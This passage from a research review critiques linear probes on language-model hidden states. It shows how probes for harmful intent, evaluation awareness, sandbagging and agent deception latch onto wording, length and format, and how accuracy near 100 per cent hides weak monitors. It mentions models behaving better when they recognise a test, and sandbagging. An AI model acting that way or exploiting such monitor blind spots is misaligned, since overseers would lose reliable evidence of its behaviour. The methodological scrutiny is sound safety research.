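Together, the two experiments are good evidence of reliance on phrasing, but they have weaknesses. Under the rewriting prompt, GPT-4o had to replace dangerous words with harmless ones that sound or look similar. The prompt's examples changed "bomb" to "book" and "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Such substitutions produce odd sentences, and a language model may well process "lauder clothes" as a misspelled reference to laundering. GPT-4o also had to preserve the original meaning, which conflicts with making the text harmless, so some of the flagged rewrites may have remained slightly harmful.

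The paraphrases may have removed this strangeness along with the phrasing. They may also have resembled the harmless training data more closely, because an earlier OpenAI model wrote most of Alpaca's instructions. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would have been a useful comparison. If the probes had classified those paraphrases as harmless too, phrasing would account for nearly everything the probes detected, whereas continuing to flag them would suggest that the probes also detected something closer to harm.

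Wang and colleagues tested whether probes rely on alarming words by using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that contain dangerous-sounding vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes flagged 40 to 80 per cent of them. This is a serious failure for a safety filter, but it does not isolate the effect of the alarming words. Harmful questions in the training data also often open with "How can I", so some of the prompts might have been flagged even without their alarming words.

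*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem in probes that monitor a text as the model processes it. These probes often misclassified harmless prompts that contained sensitive biological terms, which would cause trouble for biologists. The paper makes the probe combine evidence from several parts of the text before raising an alarm, so that a single word can't trigger one.

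*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the largest drop. Across several language models, the AUROC of its probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on those words. If the words had been the only information available to the probes, removing them should have left the AUROC at chance, which is 0.5. Instead the ranking reversed, as in the two-feature example. The edited prompts still differed in a way that the probes could detect, and reversing the scores would have given an AUROC above 0.90.

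The remaining difference could be a by-product of the editing. For instance, if harmful prompts lost more words than harmless ones, they may have ended up shorter or more broken. The result therefore can't show that the hidden states contained no information about intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses when the paper compared benign and malicious prompts that share a vocabulary. Training on such pairs improved the results substantially in a pilot study.

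Removing text had a more moderate effect in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, which tested probes for sandbagging, biased answers and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions to the model or its written reasoning, reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points. The paper also tested probes on models trained to show a behaviour without mentioning it. The probes' AUROC on these models was 0.51 for sandbagging and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.89 and 0.74 in the unfiltered tests.

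An AUROC of 0.51 is practically chance, which is what we would expect if the probe had learned to detect only textual evidence. It could also mean that the specially trained models had no linearly readable representation of sandbagging. Training a new probe on those models would help distinguish the two explanations, because success would rule out the second.

### Whether the network lacks the concept

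Wang and colleagues asked three of the models they had probed whether each prompt was malicious, giving no examples and allowing only "Yes" or "No". The models correctly answered "Yes" for 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of AdvBench prompts and 96.5 to 99.5 per cent of HarmBench prompts, and almost never called a harmless prompt from Alpaca or Dolly malicious. Probes trained on other data had missed most of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench on the same models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but that the probes do not detect this.

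This conclusion goes slightly beyond what the test showed. The models answered questions about ordinary harmful and harmless datasets, in which alarming words are a good guide to the correct answer. Results for the harmless rewrites or XSTest would have been more informative. The question may also have prompted the models to work out information that their hidden states did not contain when they processed the request alone. The high accuracy still shows that the models can obtain the information, so a probe's poor transfer is not evidence that they lack it.

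The group also plotted the hidden states along the directions in which they varied most, and harmful prompts fell close to their harmless rewrites. This shows that sentence structure strongly influences the hidden states. The model could still represent harm separately, because a feature can account for little of the variance and still be linearly decodable, as Lampinen and colleagues found in their experiments.

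A better test of absence uses training data in which alarming words do not predict the label. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, including the 200 harmful counterparts to its harmless prompts, such as "How can I kill a person?" Each test used both the harmless and harmful versions of a prompt type left out of training. The probes had AUROCs from 0.878 to 0.931 across four models. The best text-only classifier, which counted short character sequences, had an AUROC of 0.728, and a classifier based on single words had 0.679.

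The hidden states therefore contained information relevant to harm that these text classifiers could not extract. The four models had not yet received the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant, so the information did not depend on that training. But the text classifiers had to learn what words mean from only a few hundred prompts, while the language models had already learned it from huge amounts of text. A probe may be using knowledge of word meanings, such as that a "process" is not a living thing, which is more than word counts but less than a general concept of harm.

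Tsatsos's second test supports this more cautious reading. It used OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that automated moderation classed as either toxic or benign despite sounding harmful. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe's difference from the classifier was within the margin of error. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged 59 to 81 per cent of the toxic prompts, 29 to 42 per cent of the benign ones that sound harmful, and at most 3 per cent of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The probes could partly distinguish toxic prompts from those that only sounded harmful, but they still responded to the appearance of harm.

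*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports a much cleaner separation between harmful prompts and XSTest's harmless ones, with an AUROC of 1.000 in six versions of small Qwen models, including some altered so that they could no longer refuse requests. Its detector measures how far the direction of a prompt's hidden state deviates from a reference. The result is hard to explain if the hidden states carry no information about harmfulness, but a difference in source or style between the two sets of prompts could also have produced it.

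*Segment-Level Coherence* reports that probes trained on ordinary models kept an AUROC of up to 98.85 per cent on models fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers that replace individual characters. The probes can't have relied on the original tokens, because the cipher had replaced them, but they may still have relied on words, since a model that can decode the cipher could reconstruct the words internally.

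Ray Choudhury and Kalra tested for the absence of grammatical concepts by comparing BERT and the similar model RoBERTa with untrained copies. They removed every test item that could be solved by memorising words and measured the relative fall in accuracy. Some fall is to be expected, because the remaining items include the ambiguous and unfamiliar words. But when the task was to divide sentences into short phrases, a linear classifier's accuracy fell by 12 per cent with BERT and by 25 per cent with its untrained copy. Accuracy fell more with the untrained networks in 11 of the 17 datasets. In most of the others, the two falls were nearly equal, often because memorisation had solved few items.

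Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that classifiers on untrained networks depend heavily on memorised words, and that trained networks encode grammatical knowledge which the biased test data had partly hidden. Their experiment shows that trained networks provide information beyond the word's identity. That information could be grammatical structure or a more accurate record of the neighbouring words, so the experiment does not rule out Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis.

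## Token counts, token position and prompt format as cues

Two sets of prompts can share a vocabulary but differ in token count, layout, and how the tokenizer splits their words. If any of these differences predicts the label, a probe can use it as a shortcut feature.

### What tokenisation leaves in a hidden state

A language model looks up a fixed vector, or embedding, for each token before its first layer. The same word can have several embeddings, because tokenizers may split it differently depending on its spelling and whether a space precedes it. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, give the example of "dictionary" in GPT models, whose tokenizers treat a preceding space as part of the token. The word is one token after a space, but is otherwise split into "d" and "ictionary". The misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimate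 that a long word of this kind has over 200 tokenizations, counting all its forms and misspellings.

A hidden state can reveal whether a token begins a word and whether it is a fragment of a rare or misspelled word. Tokenizers also split numbers differently. Llama 3 models put up to three digits in one token, while Qwen models give each digit its own, so "1048" takes two tokens in Llama 3 and four in Qwen. If the wrong answers in an arithmetic dataset tend to be longer numbers, a probe can use the token count to detect them.

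Embeddings contain information about spelling, although the model's input isn't split into individual letters. For each letter of the alphabet, Kaushal and Mahowald trained a small neural network to tell from a token's embedding whether the token contains that letter. Half the tokens did, and different forms of the same word never appeared in both training and test data. The average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 93.7 with embeddings from the model GPT-J and 48.4 with random embeddings. Grammar explains some of this, since 85 per cent of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12 per cent of all words. But a classifier given only the predicted part of speech and type of name scored 61.2.

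A linear probe may not be able to use this information directly. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a linear classifier could not extract characters from token embeddings, so its experiments used a nonlinear classifier. The paper's task was also harder, because the classifier had to name the letter at a given position.

The way a tokenizer splits words matters most when a probe reads only one piece of each word. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models to predict a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, from the hidden state of its last piece. GPT tokenizers cut "dictionaries" so that the last piece is "aries", which is a strong hint that the word is plural. If this were the main source of the probes' accuracy, models that split more words should do better. They did not:

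| Model | Words split into several tokens | Inflection accuracy at middle depth |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 7 per cent | 97.7 per cent |
| Gemma 2 2B | 17 per cent | 96.3 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 per cent | 97.4 per cent |
| GPT-2 Small | 42 per cent | 97.1 per cent |

The comparison is rough because the models differ in many other ways and all the scores are near the ceiling. Comparing split and unsplit words within one model would be a more direct test.

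Frequency had a clearer effect. For BERT Base, the linear probes averaged 97.1 per cent on singular nouns, the largest category, but only 75.9 per cent on superlatives, which made up fewer than 1 per cent of the words. A probe can therefore have high overall accuracy and still make many errors on rare forms. Kaushal and Mahowald, by contrast, found that letters were no easier to detect in common tokens than in rare ones. The number of training examples per category may explain the difference, because their probes were always trained on equal numbers of positive and negative tokens.

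### Length as a shortcut

Suppose that five harmless prompts contain 8, 10, 11, 12 and 14 tokens, and five harmful ones contain 13, 16, 18, 19 and 24. A rule that ignores the content of the prompts and calls any with more than 12 tokens harmful makes one mistake, on the harmless prompt with 14 tokens, so its accuracy is 90 per cent. The harmful prompt is longer in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so token count gives an AUROC of 0.96.

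A linear probe can apply such a rule if it receives the average of a prompt's hidden states. Imagine that a chat template adds the same five tokens to every prompt, that each of them has the value 1 along some direction, and that all other tokens have the value 0. For a prompt with $T$ tokens in total, the average along this direction is

$$\frac{5 \times 1 + (T-5) \times 0}{T} = \frac{5}{T}$$

This value is 0.25 for a 20-token prompt and 0.1 for a 50-token prompt. A cut-off of 1/6 separates prompts shorter than 30 tokens from longer ones, so a linear threshold on the average hidden state is a threshold on length.

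Real datasets often differ this much. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compared benchmark questions with messages that users had sent to a chatbot, and the median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova removed most of this difference by sorting the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drawing an equal number of user messages for each bin. This matches characters rather than tokens, so token counts may still differ if one group contains more digits, symbols or line breaks.

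### Reading the last token or averaging over all of them

A probe that reads only the last token's hidden state avoids the length effects of averaging over tokens, but length can still influence it because attention can carry information about position into that state. The probe is also especially sensitive to how the prompt ends. If most harmful prompts end in a question mark and most harmless ones in a full stop, the last token alone predicts the label, unless a template adds the same closing tokens to every prompt.

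A probe that averages over tokens can pick up format cues from anywhere in the text, such as tags, answer options or a long explanation before the answer. A change of format can therefore help this probe and harm one that reads the end of the text, or the reverse.

The choice affected the results of Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which matters because a model might behave better in a safety test than in normal use. They computed a direction for it from 16 pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair contain the same task but one presents it as a real user's request and the other as a test. They subtracted the average hidden state of the test versions from that of the user versions, then used the resulting direction to score new prompts by their position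 along it. These prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and MASK, a benchmark for honesty.

All six models had at least one layer with an AUROC above 0.7 at the last token. For Nemotron, which has 49 billion parameters, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers but near chance in the middle and late ones. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the score over all tokens instead, the middle layers did separate the two groups, but with an AUROC of about 0.3. These layers therefore seem to contain no usable signal when the score is taken at the last token, but a reversed signal when it is averaged.

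Heidari and colleagues suggest that Nemotron's training may have spread the relevant information over more tokens. However, they also found that the cut-off they calibrated on two other benchmarks was reversed on MASK. A direction that represents being tested should place all benchmarks on the same side of ordinary conversation, but one that responds to length, topic or style might not, and they report that the datasets differ in all three.

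They argue that the 16 pairs protect against such surface features because the two prompts in each pair are matched in style, length and topic. Matching makes these features less likely to shape the direction, but the direction may still respond to them in the test data. As another safeguard, they scored the same prompts along random directions, which gave an average AUROC of about 0.5. That average would be close to 0.5 even if length easily separated the two datasets, because for every direction with an AUROC of 0.8, the opposite direction has an AUROC of 0.2, and random sampling is equally likely to pick either. The spread of AUROCs around 0.5 across individual random directions would be more informative.

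### Whether probes for evaluation awareness detect the format of a test

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, which come from ordinary use. The probes generalised to other real prompts of both kinds, and the paper took this as a sign that current models represent the distinction internally. But benchmarks tend to look alike, so a probe that detects multiple-choice options or the layout of a word problem could also generalise across benchmarks.

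Devbunova tested this by varying format and purpose separately. The formatted tests were questions from three benchmarks, and the casual tests were opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark. The casual deployment prompts were users' messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the formatted deployment prompts, another language model rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or word problems.

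One probe was trained only on formatted tests and casual deployment prompts, as in a typical study, and another was trained on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training data | Formatted tests | Casual tests | Casual deployment | Formatted deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
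| All four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The predictions of the probe trained on two groups matched the prompt's format almost perfectly, regardless of the prompt's origin. Tone did not explain this, because the probe classified almost none of the user messages as tests when they were rewritten in formal, academic language without answer options. An accidental cue partly hid the effect at first, because the rewriting model had filled in an answer in some rewrites. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

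This is strong evidence that the usual training data produce a format detector, but weaker evidence that the probe is wrong about the model. A user's question rewritten with options A to D looks like an exam question, and a model that was aware of evaluations might well classify it as one. Nothing in the first line of a casual dialogue indicates a test. The labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what a model could infer from the prompt.

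Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four groups learned the underlying concept, but it could have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts instead. Every deployment prompt began as a ShareGPT message, and every test prompt came from one of four benchmarks. The rewriting preserved the subjects that ShareGPT users ask about, so the probe could have relied on those. When given 920 prompts from two new benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, the probe classified none as tests, which supports the explanation that it learned sources. A model might misclassify those prompts as real harmful requests, but the result still does not support the idea that the probe detects tests in general.

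*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) raises a related problem for directions built from contrasting prompts, like those of Heidari and colleagues. The surface form of the prompts largely predicted the labels used to score such probes, and a direction built to contain no information about evaluation recovered much of each published score. The choice of contrasting prompts also determined whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. The paper recommends using many pairs of prompts, reporting the score for each pair, and scoring a direction without relevant content the same way.

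Researchers can also match the format when they choose training examples. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) did this for six of its ten probes. The positive examples were the first sentences in which a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested, and the negative examples were sentences of similar length and format from reasoning that never mentioned it. No prompt contributed examples to both the training and test sets. This design removes several of the cues discussed here, but the positive sentences still contain words about testing.

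### Reasoning types that coincide with benchmarks

Sahoo and colleagues drew each type of reasoning from a single benchmark, so source and label are completely confounded in their data. They gave 750 questions, 250 of each type, to the model Qwen3-14B. The deductive questions came from LogiQA 2.0, a test of formal logic, and the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The abductive ones came from αNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. They concede that the match between benchmark and reasoning type is imperfect and that science questions may call for several kinds of reasoning.

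Sahoo and colleagues trained one probe to identify the type of reasoning and another to identify the benchmark, and both scored 100 per cent accuracy. The two probes had the same task with different names for the classes, so they were bound to agree. Their agreement is a useful warning that the labels are confounded, but it does not show which property the probes detected.

The number of answer options is one cue, since LogiQA and ARC questions have four and αNLI questions have two. A classifier that predicts "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four labels all 250 αNLI and all 250 LogiQA questions correctly, for an accuracy of 66.7 per cent on the 750 questions. Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3 per cent for a logistic regression on the number of options. A classifier that always gives the same answer would get the same score, so they probably made a mistake in fitting the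 regression or recording the feature.

With only the 500 four-option questions, the probe still separated LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly, so option count cannot be the whole explanation. Differences in vocabulary, subject, length or type of reasoning could each account for the separation.

### What happens when researchers regress out the source

Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict the hidden states from the benchmark and other format features, then subtracted those predictions from the hidden states. On the residuals, the reasoning probe's accuracy fell to chance, about 33.5 per cent, and the benchmark probe's accuracy fell to the same level.

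The fall in accuracy does not show that the probe relied on format, because the method can also erase a genuine representation of reasoning. Suppose that one number in the hidden state perfectly records the type of reasoning, with 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction. Each type comes from a single benchmark, such as LogiQA for deduction, so a regression on the benchmark predicts this number exactly. Subtracting the prediction leaves 0 for every question.

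The same happens with real hidden states, which vary within each class. A regression that includes an indicator for each benchmark makes the residuals $r_i$ of every benchmark average zero. Now consider a logistic-regression probe whose weights are all zero, so that it gives each of the three types a probability of 1/3. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights for type $k$ is

$$\sum_i \left(\tfrac{1}{3} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\right) r_i \;=\; \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_i r_i \;-\! \sum_{i:\,y_i = k} r_i \;=\; 0$$

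where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 if question $i$ belongs to type $k$ and 0 otherwise. Both sums are zero because the residuals of each type average zero. The loss is convex, so a point with zero gradient is its minimum, and training can do no better than ignore the residuals. In practice the result is approximate, because Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks the predictions slightly, and fitted the probes on subsets of the data. A fall to about chance was therefore to be expected whether or not Qwen represents types of reasoning.

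Regressing out a confound is more useful when the confound overlaps only partly with the label, but doing so still removes some of the real signal. Let the label $y$ and the confound $z$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, with correlation $\rho$, and suppose the hidden state records only $y$. Regressing the hidden state on $z$ predicts $\rho z$ and leaves a residual of $y - \rho z$. Among positive examples $z$ averages $\rho$, so the residual averages $1 - \rho^2$ instead of 1. At a correlation of 0.5, three quarters of the gap between the classes remains. At 0.9 only 19 per cent remains, which noise can easily hide, and at 1 the gap is zero.

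Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the benchmark may have removed genuine signal. They propose a milder test that would remove only the number of options and the response length, but they did not run it. Removing length could also remove some genuine signal, because the model writes its response after the hidden state they probed, and a model that is about to reason differently may write a longer or shorter answer.

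They also looked for differences in the model's written reasoning. They used the model's last-layer hidden states to compare each solution with a short description of each type of reasoning, then assigned it to the most similar type. The assigned type matched the benchmark's type 42.5 per cent of the time. They call this marginally above the 33.3 per cent expected by chance and infer that Qwen reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But with several hundred solutions, the difference is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be an accident. A crude measure of similarity would also give low agreement even if the model's reasoning did vary.

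Their last experiment tested whether the separation between the classes affects the model's answers. They took the direction from the average hidden state of one type to that of another and added it to the hidden states at layer 32 while the model answered questions it had previously got wrong. The model now answered 40.0 per cent of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7 per cent for 20 random directions of the same size. The reported p-value of 0.286 corresponds to five of the random directions doing at least as well:

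$$p = \frac{5+1}{20+1} \approx 0.286$$

This gives no good evidence that the direction has a special effect, but the experiment had little chance of finding one. It used at most 15 questions, so an accuracy of 40 per cent means about six correct answers. Even if the direction had beaten all 20 random ones, the p-value would have been 1/21, or 0.048. Accuracy was also a poor choice of outcome, because a direction could change how a model reasons without making its answers correct. Sahoo and colleagues report that the type of reasoning changed at similar rates for both kinds of direction, though on the same few questions.

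These data cannot show whether Qwen represents types of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues suggest two better designs. One uses benchmarks that present all types of reasoning in the same format, and the other probes for different kinds of question within LogiQA. Because all the questions in the second design come from LogiQA, a probe could not succeed by recognising the benchmark, although the kinds of question might still differ in wording or length.

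## What a score near 100 per cent hides

### The same accuracy from very different separations

Suppose a linear probe's scores, $w \cdot h + b$, are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in each class, the two classes are equally common, and their mean scores are $D$ standard deviations apart. The best cut-off is halfway between the means. The probe then misclassifies an example only when its score is more than $D/2$ standard deviations from its class mean in the direction of the other class, so the probe's accuracy is $\Phi(D/2)$.

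| Separation $D$ | Accuracy (per cent) | Error rate (per cent) | Accuracy if a shift halves $D$ (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1 | 15.9 | 69.1 |
| 4 | 97.7 | 2.3 | 84.1 |
| 6 | 99.87 | 0.13 | 93.3 |
| 8 | 99.997 | 0.003 | 97.7 |

A probe with a separation of 8 is only 2.3 percentage points more accurate than one with a separation of 4, because the weaker probe already scores 97.7 per cent. If a distribution shift halves both separations, the accuracies fall to 97.7 and 84.1 per cent, and the gap grows to 13.6 points.

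Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect shifts like this. The inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy to the probit scale, where the accuracy of the probe in this example is $D/2$. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) showed that if the difficulty of images is normally distributed, a classifier's probit accuracy on a new test set is a linear function of its probit accuracy on the old one. Real classifiers come close to this. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), a straight line explained 98.1 per cent of the variance for the image benchmark CIFAR-10 on the ordinary scale and 99.6 per cent on the probit scale. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports similar improvements in fit.

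Shortcuts break this regularity. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relationship stayed nonlinear even on the probit scale when the data contained spurious correlations. In the earlier two-feature example, the probe that relied on the shortcut had a separation of 6.3, compared with 2 for a probe that used only the concept. It was still almost always wrong once the shortcut reversed, because a large separation protects against shifts that shrink it but not against shifts that change its sign.

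The ceiling also hides differences between layers. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) probed the image classifier ResNet-152 for the difference between animals and objects. Accuracy levelled off around layer 124, so it could not be used to distinguish the layers after that. The overall arrangement of the hidden states can also differ at the same accuracy. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a probe can succeed because the property's directions dominate the hidden states, or because the property is linearly readable within a much larger curved structure. The paper argues that this difference matters for how well the network performs on new kinds of data.

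### How little a small test set can establish

Most probe experiments have too few test examples to distinguish an accuracy of 97.7 per cent from one of 99.997 per cent. A probe with a true accuracy of 97.7 per cent will make no mistakes on 64 test items with probability $0.977^{64}$, or about 23 per cent. It would then tie with a probe whose true error rate is 700 times lower.

To find the highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95 per cent confidence, one looks for the rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

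$$(1-p)^{64} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/64} \approx 0.046$$

A probe that makes no errors on 64 items could therefore still have a true error rate as high as 4.6 per cent. For larger samples, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, which is known as the "rule of three". It would take about 95,000 test items without an error to show that an error rate is as low as that of the probe with a separation of 8.

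The usual error bars don't show this uncertainty. They are based on the standard error $\sqrt{\hat a(1-\hat a)/n}$, where $\hat a$ is the measured accuracy, which is zero when every answer is right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that such intervals are too narrow in general. With 100 questions, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for 64 correct answers out of 64 runs from 94.3 to 100 per cent. These calculations all assume independent test items, which Aiersilan's statements probably were not.

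Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test results, gives an interval of zero width when the results contain no errors, because the resamples contain none either. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, describes the same problem in an experiment on refusals by the model GPT-OSS-20B. Inserting reasoning that a harmful request was acceptable reversed none of seven refusals, and the bootstrap interval had a width of zero. By the exact formula, zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate of about 35 per cent, even though the refusals looked irreversible. In a later experiment, a strong version of the inserted reasoning reversed six refusals out of ten.

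### Measures that resolve more than accuracy

Reporting errors instead of successes makes differences near the ceiling easier to see. The gap between error rates of 2.3 and 0.003 per cent is more noticeable than the gap between accuracies of 97.7 and 99.997 per cent. The log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, also make the difference clearer, rising from 3.8 to 10.4 as the separation doubles. But both measures only rescale the count of mistakes, so two probes that make no mistakes both have an error rate of zero and infinite log-odds.

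The probe's scores contain more information than its count of mistakes. Researchers can estimate $D$ by dividing the difference between the two classes' mean scores by the standard deviation within each class. In the normal model, with 32 test examples per class, the estimates would have standard errors of about 0.4 for a true separation of 4 and 0.75 for a separation of 8. Those 64 examples would then be enough to tell the two probes apart, even if both scored 100 per cent on them. Dividing by the standard deviation is necessary because logistic regression can make all its scores larger just by increasing its weights. However, the estimate provides little information about the rare extreme scores that determine the error rate when the separation is large.

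For a monitor, recall at a fixed low false-positive rate is often more useful. Researchers set the cut-off so that the probe flags, say, 1 per cent of negative examples, then measure the share of positive examples it catches. In the normal model, this recall is $\Phi(D - 2.33)$. Lowering $D$ from 4 to 3 reduces AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.983, but it reduces recall from 95 to 75 per cent. At $D = 8$, recall at 1 per cent is also at its ceiling, so distinguishing still better probes requires a lower false-positive rate and many more negative examples.

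Real scores can be much less favourable than the normal model predicts. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and used another language model to judge whether each agent's report to the user was deceptive. They ran the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained linear probes on its hidden states. The probe for falsification (explicit false claims) had an AUROC of 0.979 on transcripts from Google's Gemini models. Its recall was 18.9 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, 56.8 per cent at 2 per cent, and 100 per cent at 5 per cent.

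If the scores were normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.979 would imply a recall of about 71 per cent at the strictest of these settings. The actual recall was just over a quarter of that, so AUROC was a poor guide to how the probe would work as a monitor. Zhang and colleagues also set the false-positive rates per turn but measured recall per transcript. Agents' runs averaged 16 turns, so a false-positive rate of 5 per cent per turn could mean false alarms in a much larger share of honest runs. The recall figures are also imprecise because there were only 37 positive transcripts.

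The choice between AUROC and recall depends on the purpose. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) prefers AUROC because it compares how well different representations separate truthful from deceptive states without needing a cut-off, and it leaves low false-positive rates to later work. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) argues that recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate can matter more in high-stakes monitoring, where false alarms cause serious problems. Near the ceiling, the case for recall is stronger even for research, because AUROC has little room left to vary.

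### Wrong labels lower the ceiling

If some test labels are wrong, even a perfect probe can't be expected to score 100 per cent. Suppose that a share $e$ of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong at random, and that the probe's true accuracy is $a$. It gets credit for right predictions on correctly labelled items and for wrong predictions on mislabelled ones, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

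If 3 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect probe scores 97 per cent. The probes with separations of 8 and 4 score 97.0 and 94.9 per cent. The gap in accuracy is almost the same as before, but the measured error rates are now 3.0 and 5.1 per cent, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 700. Label noise removes most of the advantage of comparing error rates.

Part-of-speech tagging, a common task for probes, has such a ceiling. The early documentation for the Penn Treebank, the best-known English dataset, gave an error rate of about 3 per cent for its tags. Manning, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, examined why taggers had got stuck at about 97.3 per cent accuracy on the dataset's newspaper text. In a sample of 100 errors, the official tag was clearly wrong in 15.5 per cent of cases (the half comes from errors that fitted two categories), and in another 28 per cent the annotators had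 been inconsistent or had no rule to follow. In an early experiment, two people who tagged text independently disagreed on 7.2 per cent of words.

Taggers could score slightly above 97 per cent because annotators' mistakes are not random. Manning cites an earlier finding that the annotator's name was one of the best predictors of the tag. A classifier can learn annotators' habits, which act as shortcut features in the labels, and a score above the supposed ceiling may be a sign that it has learned them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found a possible modern case among reward models, which rate other models' answers. One matched 78 per cent of the wrong labels the audit detected, compared with 38 per cent for its peers. That model may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it.

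Wrong labels matter most for the best systems, because they make few real mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42 to 48 per cent of the errors of the five most accurate image models were on images that the paper's checks had flagged as mislabelled. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* concludes that when the leading systems are within a point of one another, a few per cent of wrong labels can determine their ranking. When the paper corrected 211 labels in a test of word meanings, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers went from being marked wrong to being marked right, and 5 went the other way.

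Label errors can also hide failures, because researchers get used to blaming the remaining mistakes on the data. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) cleaned up fifteen benchmarks and found that leading models of the time still failed some elementary mathematics problems. Labels for deception or harmful intent are probably less reliable than those for grammar or arithmetic. A language model produced the labels in AgentDecept, and relabelling two of its 37 positive transcripts could change recall by about five points.

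### Measuring how much noise a probe can tolerate

Another way to compare representations when probes score near 100 per cent is to add noise to the hidden states until the probes fail. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied this to the early training of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, using 37 published checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from step 0 to step 36,000. The probes had to distinguish moral from neutral sentences in pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". For each layer, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on the unaltered hidden states, averaged over all tokens, then added random normal noise to every number in the test examples' hidden states. The critical noise is the smallest standard deviation $\sigma$, from a fixed list of values, at which accuracy falls below 60 per cent.

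The separation example shows why this measure can keep changing when accuracy does not. Let the class means lie a distance $\Delta$ apart along the probe's direction, with a standard deviation of $s$ within each class, so that $D = \Delta/s$. The noise raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, and accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Accuracy falls to 60 per cent when the fraction inside the brackets equals 0.253. With $s = 1$, that happens at a noise level of 7.8 for a separation of 4 and 15.8 for a separation of 8. The critical noise doubles, while clean accuracy changes by only 2.3 points.

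The critical noise also depends on the scale of the activations, which is a weakness. Multiplying every activation by 2 doubles both $\Delta$ and $s$, so $D$ and the clean accuracy stay the same, but the critical noise doubles. A probe with a separation of 4 then appears as robust as one with a separation of 8, although its classes overlap as much as before.

In OLMo-2 1B, accuracy rose quickly and then stayed near 95 per cent, while the critical noise went on changing:

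| Training step | Mean accuracy over 16 layers (per cent) | Mean critical noise, not normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 73.1 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 94.2 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 94.6 | 18.4 |
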